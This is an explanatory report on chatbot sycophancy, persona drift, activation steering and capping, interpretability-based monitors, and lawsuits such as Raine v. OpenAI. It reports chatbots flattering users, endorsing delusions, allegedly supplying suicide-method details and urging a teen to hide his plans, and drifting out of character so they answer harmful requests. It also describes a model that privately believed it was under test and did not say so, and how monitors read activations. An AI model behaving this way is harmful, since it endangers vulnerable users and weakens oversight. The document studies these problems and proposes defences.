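OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o to developers after retiring it from ChatGPT. Some users were building their own versions before the retirement, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Anyone who did so through the developer interface may have ended up with a more dangerous chatbot, since Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved worse there than in ChatGPT.

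### Replika's users after the 2023 update

A company can cause similar grief by changing a chatbot without withdrawing it. In February 2023, Luka stopped the companions in its Replika app from engaging in erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Users found that companions that had been affectionate the day before now changed the subject. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February 1.

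In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual after the update. The more strongly users felt this, the more they tended to mourn and to devalue the new version relative to the original. In further studies, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and mourned its loss more than the loss of other products.

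This grief is a real harm, even if the companion never had any feelings. It doesn't rule out retraining, because people can also grieve when they leave a harmful relationship, but it gives companies a reason to change a companion no more than they need to. If much of the pain comes from feeling that the companion's identity is lost, a company might reduce it by keeping the companion's name, memories and manner of speaking while training it to stop endorsing delusions. This would be hardest with users who value the constant agreement itself.

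### A request to stop an update in Vermont

In March 2026, a user named Seth Brunell asked a court in Vermont to stop OpenAI from altering its software. He said he had identified four entities in it, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the changes would harm or destroy them. He wanted an emergency order before OpenAI could respond. Judge Daniel Richardson refused the request the same day.

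The ruling, Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), rests mainly on *standing*, the rule that people must sue over an injury of their own. Brunell was trying to speak for the four entities, but he had no legal relationship with them and was not a lawyer. Richardson added that Brunell had assumed things he would have had to establish, including that the entities were autonomous, that they had rights overriding OpenAI's control of its own software, and that they could appoint him to represent them.

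Brunell's own claim failed for a different reason. An emergency order requires harm that money can't repair, and the harm he claimed for himself appeared to be lost income. Richardson treated Brunell's access to the service as a matter of contract.

The decision gives other users little help, but it leaves some questions unsettled. Brunell had also said that losing contact with the entities would cause harm, but he based his request mainly on what would happen to the entities themselves. The court therefore did not examine whether a user's own grief could ever justify delaying an update. It also left the case open, with a hearing to follow once Brunell had formally notified OpenAI. A user who relied on a contract or a company's promise of long notice would be making a different argument.

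### What these measures cost the company

Testing a model can be cheap. The DelusionEval runs cost about $3,479 in total, and a single run of one model cost at most $228. A company can't blame computing costs for releasing a chatbot without testing it on long, troubled conversations. Human judgement costs more. For the October update, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies, wrote ideal ones and analysed the model's.

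The larger cost may be commercial. In the trial before the April 2025 release, users liked the more sycophantic model, so a company that removes the flattery should expect some users to like the result less. Those users can leave for a warmer competitor, and OpenAI and Luka both gave in to complaints within weeks. But a company that keeps a flattering model in service also risks lawsuits, such as the wrongful death suits over GPT-4o, and retiring the model doesn't remove claims over past conversations.

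## Steering the model while it runs

A company can also use activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes while it writes a reply, without changing the model's weights. Some versions act only when the model drifts out of its usual range. Most of the experiments below use models that anyone can download, because steering requires access to a model's internal state.

### Finding a direction for flattery

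Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, which researchers call an *activation*. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where the same arithmetic applies. If the activations for flattering replies cluster in one region and those for honest replies in another, the direction from the honest region to the flattering one represents flattery.

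To find the direction, researchers have the model write replies with and without the trait, then average the activations in each group:

direction = average with the trait − average without it

They usually rescale the result to a length of 1 and call it v. If h is the activation at some layer, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + α × v

where α sets the strength. A positive α adds the trait, and a negative α subtracts it.

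*Activation capping* changes h only if it passes a limit, τ:

h′ = h − v × max(h·v − τ, 0)

h·v measures how far the activation h lies along the direction v. Multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results gives its value.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, which averaged (5, 4) in flattering replies and (1, 1) in honest ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The table shows what happens to two replies if engineers subtract 3 units of flattery or cap it at 4.

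| Reply | Activation | Position along v | After subtracting 3 | After capping at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | (6, 2) | 6 | (3.6, 0.2), position 3 | (4.4, 0.8), position 4 |
| Honest | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (−0.4, −0.8), position −0.8 | Unchanged |

Subtraction also moves the honest reply, which needed no correction, and might make the model needlessly critical. Capping leaves that reply alone.

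### Persona vectors and sycophancy

In 2025, Chen, Arditi, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and colleagues automated the search for such directions, which they called *persona vectors*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Software turns the description into contrasting replies, filters them and calculates the difference. The traits included sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers showed that they could control sycophancy by steering and use the same vectors to detect when further training had shifted a model's character. They also proposed steering a model during training to prevent such shifts.

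Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, asked whether a vector has to target sycophancy to reduce it. They gave two models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. Gemma chose the answer that agreed with the user 59.7% of the time, and Qwen 84%. They then compared ready-made vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) with a purpose-built vector made from about 2,000 questions with sycophantic and honest answers. On average, the ready-made vectors reduced the models' preference for the agreeing answer 68% as much as the purpose-built one did on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen.

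Steering had a modest effect on Gemma's actual choices. The purpose-built vector lowered the rate of agreement by 8.9 percentage points and the Skeptic vector by 9.6, to roughly 50%. A model picking answers at random would also agree half the time, so the lower rate doesn't by itself show better judgement. Kelkar and colleagues also pushed the models in random directions with the same force. This barely changed Gemma's preference for agreeing, which suggests that the direction mattered. On Qwen, random pushes also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the improvement may have come simply from disturbing the model.

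Qwen still gave the correct answer on all 16 factual claims when the researchers steered it toward the Skeptic or the Judge. Sixteen claims are too few to rule out a loss of accuracy, and the researchers did not test general ability. Steering too hard can also ruin the text. At the highest strength, one role vector made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth". The experiment used single questions, so it can't show whether steering would keep a chatbot honest through a conversation as long as Allan Brooks'.

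### The assistant axis and persona drift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general direction that tracks how close a model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and collected 1,200 replies for each. The *assistant axis* is the model's average activation when it answered as itself minus the average across the characters. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end of the axis, and ghosts and bards lie near the other.

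When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from the assistant's end, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain similar mystical themes, but the resemblance is only suggestive because Lu and colleagues did not examine GPT-4o, the main model in those logs.

*Persona drift* is a model's gradual departure from the character that post-training gave it. To see which conversations cause it, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever AI played the user.

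Messages tended to cause drift when they pressed the model to reflect on itself or describe its inner experience, asked it to write in a particular author's voice, or disclosed something emotional. One such disclosure came from a user whose hands had shaken badly in a pottery class. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model in character.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This is a reason to doubt that turn limits would stop drift, because a user can send the same kind of message in a new chat. However, what a user writes also depends on the conversation so far.

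Longer sessions may cause drift even in practical work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in tone and how they presented themselves. Condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably reset the models. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed stable in coding, but they studied much shorter conversations, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

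Drift matters for safety only if it makes harm more likely. In another test, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a character and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model answered the harmful question, with a moderate correlation of 0.39–0.52. Models near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers. But the axis doesn't measure harmfulness itself, since the "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from the assistant and the demon gave more harmful replies.

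### What capping changed

Because high positions on this axis are safer, Lu and colleagues used a floor instead of a ceiling, replacing "max" with "min" in the capping formula. They set the floor near the typical value for the model's ordinary replies and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tested 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request.

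Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on the combined scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It is only a partial defence, since a model that complied with 70% of these prompts without it would still comply with about 28%. The result may also slightly overstate how well capping works, because the researchers chose the best of many settings by comparing these same kinds of score. None of the four tests measured creative writing. A novelist who wants an unusual voice, or someone whose companion app depends on a strong persona, may notice a loss that the tests didn't detect.

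The researchers also replayed the user messages from a few troubling conversations. In one, the simulated user came to believe they were developing a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and called them a pioneer. With capping, it hedged its claims about AI consciousness and did not reinforce the belief. In another conversation, Llama without capping endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

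These cases resemble delusional spirals and self-harm more closely than multiple-choice questions do. But the researchers chose them as illustrations, and a real user might have answered the capped replies differently. The researchers did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length, and they did not claim that the capped replies were the best way to treat someone at risk.

### Side effects and unreliable directions

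Pushing a model along one direction usually changes other behaviours too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22–33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

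The side effects can also be asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Engineers therefore can't predict side effects just by checking whether two directions are similar. The best such comparison explained at most 23% of the effects Ong and colleagues measured. Their method predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68–78% of cases, so it can help engineers decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

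*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors can make a model easier to trick into harmful replies when they overlap with the direction for refusal. A company that steered a chatbot to be less preachy could accidentally weaken its refusals.

Some directions don't work well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the problem to examples that point in different directions. Suppose two pairs of flattering and honest replies differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), is close to both. If the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average would be (1, 0), which is far from both. "Harmful conversation" probably covers too many different behaviours to have one reliable direction, so a company may do better to look for narrower directions, such as one for claiming to be sentient.

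### Steering, retraining and the system prompt

The easiest way to change a model at run time is to edit the system prompt, as OpenAI did to curb GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Staff add one instruction in ordinary language, which they can read and delete. Steering takes more work, so it is only worth using if it works better than editing the prompt.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods for making two small Gemma models express a chosen concept. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. The table gives some results for the smaller model, with each quality scored from 0 to 2.

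| Method | Gain in the chosen concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Steering by average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Steering with a learned intervention (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The learned method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), trains the intervention to imitate what a written prompt does to the activations. It had the largest effect, but its replies were the least relevant to the question. Light retraining also reduced relevance more than the prompt did, so steering isn't the only method with side effects.

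Steering may do better against prompting on a chatbot company's problems than it did in this comparison. Yang and colleagues asked the models to add a concept, whereas a company would usually want to remove flattery or limit drift. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that prompting's advantage is clearest when the task is to add a concept. It also finds that steering briefly, sometimes during a single fragment of text, often keeps much of the effect with less damage to general ability.

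Research that Lu and colleagues review found that models' attention to the system prompt weakened as a conversation went on, so they strayed from the character it specified. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites the same research as finding significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between copies of LLaMA 2 70B. Steering doesn't fade in this way, because the software can apply it to every fragment of text. But a simpler remedy may be to insert a short exchange late in the conversation, which a company could do without access to the model's activations. In *ContextEcho*, one such exchange of about 78 text fragments largely restored the intended manner.

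Steering is easier to reverse than retraining. Engineers can turn it off for one conversation and leave it on for another, while undoing the GPT-4o update took OpenAI about a day. Building a steering direction can also be quick because averaging activations requires no training, but engineers still have to find a safe strength and check for side effects.

Steering also requires separate work for each model. In the sycophancy experiment, steering toward two further role vectors, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced agreement on Gemma, but on Qwen, steering away from them reduced it. Retraining changes the weights, so nobody has to keep applying the correction, though the good behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar conversations.

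Capping changes only activations that pass the limit, which is its main advantage over both retraining and a fixed prompt. It leaves the model's behavior unchanged on most coding and homework questions. It still affects some harmless conversations, because grief, philosophy and fiction can also move a model away from its usual character.

### Reading activations and changing them

A company can also monitor activations without altering them, but monitoring alone can't improve a reply. Lu and colleagues suggest tracking a model's position on the assistant axis to detect drift as it happens. After a warning, the company could steer the model, send the message to another model or ask a person to review the conversation.

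A newer tool gives the reviewer a written description of a model's activations instead of just a number. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies received a higher reward when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool showed that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

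In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text for ordinary monitors to check.

These tools can also reveal things about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned traits the model had inferred from context, such as a person's gender or occupation. A monitor that reads a chatbot's internal state during a conversation about suicide may therefore be as intrusive as one that reads the messages.

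There is much less evidence of steering in products. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues described putting capping into production as an open challenge. Companies use steering in research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Such work helps developers study a model before release, but it doesn't show that steering would be safe or effective with millions of users.

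### What an internal cause implies about fault

In a replay with capping, the user's messages and the model's weights stay the same. If the harmful reply disappears, it must have depended on something in the model's internal state that engineers could change. This test narrows down the cause more than replaying the conversation with a different model, which may differ in hundreds of ways. But it doesn't prove that drift caused the original reply, because a large enough change to the internal state can alter behaviour for unrelated reasons, as the random vectors did with Qwen.

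The user can still be part of the cause. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the user's messages were a good predictor of how far the model would be from its usual character, so a harmful dynamic can start with the user and still be measurable inside the model. But drift doesn't show that the user did anything wrong, and a company that treated it as evidence of misuse would punish people for being upset. One person in those experiments set out to manipulate the model by casting it as a broker of inside information, while another only confided in it, and both conversations moved the model in the same direction along the axis.

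## How courts divide blame between misuse and defective design

Even when engineers can show that a change inside the model would have prevented a harmful reply, a court has to decide who pays for what happened afterwards. The company usually argues that the user broke the terms of use and ignored offers of help, while the user, or a bereaved family, argues that the company sold a defective product and failed to warn anyone about it.

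### Defects, negligence and shared fault

*Product liability* makes a company responsible for injuries caused by its defective products. Under strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A company can also be liable for not warning about a danger it knew or could have known about.

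*Negligence* concerns the company's conduct. The injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused harm as a result. Thorough testing may therefore defeat a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim over the same chatbot.

Under *comparative fault*, a court can divide the blame. If a jury sets the damages at $10 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the user, the company pays $7 million. Misuse can defeat a product claim entirely, but in California it generally must be so unusual that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse may only reduce the damages.

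Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, so people usually can't sue a forum over a member's post. This defence fits chatbots poorly, because the company's own model writes the reply. A company could argue that the user's prompts supplied the harmful content, but this is hard to defend when the model has composed new advice.

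### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, dated October 22, 2025, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him detailed information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. It also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

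The Raines make seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth alleges unfair business practices, and the last two seek compensation for the parents' loss and for what Adam suffered before he died.

The plaintiffs' defective-design claim centres on OpenAI's instructions to the model. They say ChatGPT once refused outright to discuss self-harm. They allege that in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to let users who brought up self-harm feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead.

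The Raines date the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. The difference matters because if the rule ended in May 2024, it was gone before Adam started using ChatGPT regularly. The Raines say his use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, and blame the new instructions. The timing fits the February change, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have turned to the chatbot more often anyway.

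OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025, and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to OpenAI, Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described asking people for help and being ignored.

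The most disputed part of OpenAI's answer attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The terms of use require people to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also pointed to a clause telling users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of truth.

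Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

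In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined the Raines' case against OpenAI with 11 others, including Allan Brooks's, for joint handling. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused further attempts to have claims dismissed until a judge was assigned to the group. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the combined proceeding as a turning point for AI product liability, but so far the proceeding has mainly served to organise the cases.

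Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) shows that families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on December 1. No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT was defective in Adam's case.

### A rule against self-harm and a chatbot that keeps replying

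The terms of use may show that Adam used ChatGPT in a way OpenAI had forbidden, but they don't show that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen it. If the Raines quote the instructions accurately, OpenAI had told the model what to do when users talked about suicide, so it must have expected such conversations. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.35 million people a week among the 900 million weekly users reported in its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The estimate came after Adam's death, so it shows how common these conversations are but not what OpenAI knew at the time.

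OpenAI also had a way to notice when people broke the rule. The Raines allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. Hundreds of flags on one account are much harder to dismiss as false positives than a single flag. A company that detects hundreds of apparent breaches and keeps replying has a weak case for blaming the user for them.

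OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep ChatGPT replying. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of its safety team told The New York Times that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT to continue conversations about suicide and direct users to helplines, because users find being cut off jarring. This undermines the claim that OpenAI could not foresee such use, but it also supports the design under the risk-benefit test. The Raines respond that OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted material and could have done the same here. That shows it was technically possible, but refusing to provide song lyrics is much less dangerous than ending a conversation with someone in crisis. The Raines have a stronger case about the information on methods, which a chatbot could withhold while continuing to talk.

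The referrals are good evidence that some safeguards worked. But if ChatGPT made about 100 referrals, each after a different flagged message, about 277 flagged messages led to none. Some of those messages may not have needed one, and a referral does little good if the chatbot also gives dangerous advice. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. That ratio alone doesn't prove ChatGPT was at fault, because chatbots tend to write long replies, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline could add to the count. A court would need to read what ChatGPT wrote at the most dangerous moments.

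Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder for his family to prove, as they must, that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death. But the company can still be liable for a design that is dangerous to vulnerable people if it could foresee that such people would use ChatGPT. Even if a safer model gave better replies when the conversation was replayed, that could not show that Adam would have lived.

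The misuse defence is more convincing when a user hides the danger, for instance by presenting a real plan as research for a novel. Law360 reports that OpenAI makes a related argument in the Florida State University case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. However, a company that knows people commonly use a particular disguise can foresee that others will try it.

### Is a chatbot a product?

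Strict liability traditionally covers physical products but not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. A company sells chatbot software to millions of people in much the same form, as it would a toaster, but the software gives each person different advice, as a therapist would. The Raines describe ChatGPT as a product "and/or product-like software", wording that allows for a court's reluctance to treat software as an ordinary product.

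In an early test case, a mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over her teenage son's death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that a judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment barred them. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. This early ruling decided only whether the case could continue. No jury decided whether the app was defective, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others in January 2026.

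Sycophancy will be hard for courts to classify as either part of a chatbot's design, like a missing age check, or an idea, like a single sentence about the meaning of life. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users comes from training, which is a design decision, but users encounter it only through what the chatbot writes.

Plaintiffs can avoid having to show that a chatbot is a product by suing for negligence. In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog. The judge had rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred the claims. The verdict will encourage people who sue chatbot companies, but they still have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their harm.

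Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the claims were too similar to a case in state court. The plaintiff's victory lets the two cases run at the same time, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused the deaths.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight October complaints, and the states share the same lawyers. The eight lawsuits therefore shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

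The eight states mainly allege deception. They say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

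According to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026), the states are suing under consumer protection laws. This approach largely avoids both the misuse defence and the argument over what counts as a product, because the claims depend on whether ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI told the public it would. A false advertisement is still false if a user later breaks the terms of use. But a company can reduce this kind of liability by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

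### What the Raines want changed

Besides damages, the Raines ask for a court order that would affect both users and the model.

| Requested change | What it would affect |
|---|---|
| Age verification for everyone and parental consent for minors | Who may use ChatGPT |
| An automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods | Whether the user can keep talking |
| Refusals of questions about methods that users can't get around | The model's replies |
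| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Who else learns of the danger |
| Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | What users know about the risk |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Whether outsiders can check compliance |

They also seek the deletion of models and training data built from minors' conversations without appropriate safeguards. Although the family blames the design, several of its remedies would restrict users. Other plaintiffs have made requests about only the user or only the model. Jane Doe wanted OpenAI to suspend a particular user, and Seth Brunell wanted it to leave a model alone.

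Automatically ending the conversation is the riskiest of these requests. The Raines themselves quote an open letter in which clinicians recommend a gentler response, with ChatGPT telling suicidal users that it isn't human and directing them to someone they trust or a crisis line. A chatbot could do that, and refuse to discuss methods, without ending the chat.

### How liability changes what companies do

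Suppose a chatbot causes $100 million of harm each year. Retraining the model would cost $30 million a year and prevent half the harm. Excluding the users most at risk would cost $10 million in lost subscriptions and also halve the harm on the service. The table shows the company's total annual cost, depending on what share of the damages courts make it pay.

| Company's share of damages | Do nothing | Retrain the model | Exclude risky users |
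|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, because the misuse defence succeeds | $0 | $30 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $55 million | $35 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $80 million | $60 million |

If the misuse defence always succeeds, the company saves money by writing strict terms and leaving the model as it is. With these figures, retraining costs the company less than doing nothing only if it pays more than 60% of the damages. Dividing the blame equally therefore gives the company too little reason to fix the model in this example, though it may seem fair.

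Excluding users is cheaper than retraining at every level of liability. But if the excluded people move to a more dangerous chatbot, the company's legal costs fall while the total harm stays the same or rises. Liability for a defective design therefore doesn't guarantee a better design. Liability gives the company the most reason to retrain when it can't identify the people at risk, or when excluding them would mean losing many other customers.

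Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. The 377 flagged messages are among the Raines' best evidence, and the flags exist only because OpenAI had a system for detecting self-harm. Courts could reduce this effect by also holding companies responsible for dangers that reasonable monitoring would have revealed.

Lawsuits may push companies toward over-refusal too. A family can sue over a reply that encouraged suicide, but someone the chatbot refused to help is much less likely to sue, and people it helped have no reason to. Commercial pressure pushes the other way. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman wrote that ChatGPT's mental health restrictions had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without such problems, and that OpenAI would relax most of them.

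## Choosing a response and testing whether it reduced harm

A company that discovers a harmful conversation has to act long before a court divides the blame, and it may need several measures at once. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) reviewed 52 incidents for the research organisation MITRE and recommended layering safeguards so that each covers gaps in the others. These safeguards apply at six stages, from processing the user's message to displaying the answer. The company also has to decide when to restrict the user and for how long.

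### Six decisions in order

1. Is anyone in immediate danger? Trained staff should read the conversation at once. If another person is at risk, staff may have to call the police before anyone knows the cause. If the user is at risk, the chatbot should keep talking and offer human help.
2. Would the model do this with other users? Engineers should replay the conversation and try similar messages from different users. If the bad replies recur, banning one person leaves everyone else exposed.
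3. Can the company change the behaviour in time? Editing the system prompt can take hours, while retraining can take months. What matters is whether the harm could happen first.
4. What temporary limit does the company need meanwhile? It should choose the mildest one that would interrupt this particular harm. If sending risky messages to a safer model is enough, nobody has to lose an account.
5. When does the limit end? The company should set a date and a condition, such as a repaired model passing its tests. The limit should lapse on that date unless a reviewer renews it.
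6. How can the user appeal? The company should explain what it restricted and why, and somebody who didn't make the original decision should review it.

Engineers should replay the conversation even when the user is plainly to blame, because a trick that worked for one person may work for others.

### What each measure costs

Measures aimed at the user or at the model can cause the same kind of loss. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) classifies the ways people lose an AI companion, and its examples include age restrictions and routing as well as the withdrawal of GPT-4o. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a company that already has the necessary tools.

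| Measure | Who pays | Speed | Reversibility | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police referral | The user, if staff are wrong | Hours, after review | None | Staff misjudge intent |
| Suspension | The suspended user | Minutes, after review | Easy, but lost time stays lost | The user opens another account |
| Message or time limit | People with long tasks | Hours to days | Easy | The user resumes the same chat |
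| Age gate | Excluded teenagers, misjudged adults and everyone's privacy | Months | Partial, since the company has already collected the data | Minors pass as adults |
| Refusal or filter | People with legitimate sensitive questions | Days for a filter | Easy | The harm involves no explicit request |
| System prompt edit | All users, usually slightly | Hours | Easy | The effect fades in long chats |
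| Routing | People who chose another model | Hours to days | Easy | Risky messages look ordinary |
| Steering | All users of the model | Days to weeks | Easy | Other behaviours change too |
| Retraining | All users | Weeks to months | Easy if the old version still exists | Good behaviour doesn't carry over |
| Withdrawing a model | People attached to it or working with it | About a day, if a replacement is ready | Easy while the company keeps the weights | Users rebuild it elsewhere |

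Reversing a measure doesn't always undo the harm it caused. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that habits people have built around one model may not transfer to another that does the same job. Some harms are easy to reduce. Young users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) wanted time to adjust and alternatives when age restrictions took away a source of comfort.

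### An update that flatters thousands of people

Suppose a company releases an update on Monday, and users like it. By Wednesday, engineers have run 1,000 requests for advice through both the old and new versions and found that the share of replies that praise a bad plan rose from 8% in the old version to 24% in the new one.

Most affected users are in no immediate danger, but staff should look for conversations about suicide or delusions and route those to a safer model the same day. The comparison shows that the fault affects many users. If the company has kept the old version, it can restore it in about a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and edit the system prompt in the meantime. The company has no reason to suspend anyone. It can remove the temporary prompt once the old version is back, and should release the update again only after it passes tests on long conversations. Users have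 no penalty to appeal, but the company should tell them that recent advice may have been too agreeable and let them report bad replies.

The flattering replies will still be in users' chat histories, so the company could suggest that affected users start a new chat, or have the model reconsider its earlier advice.

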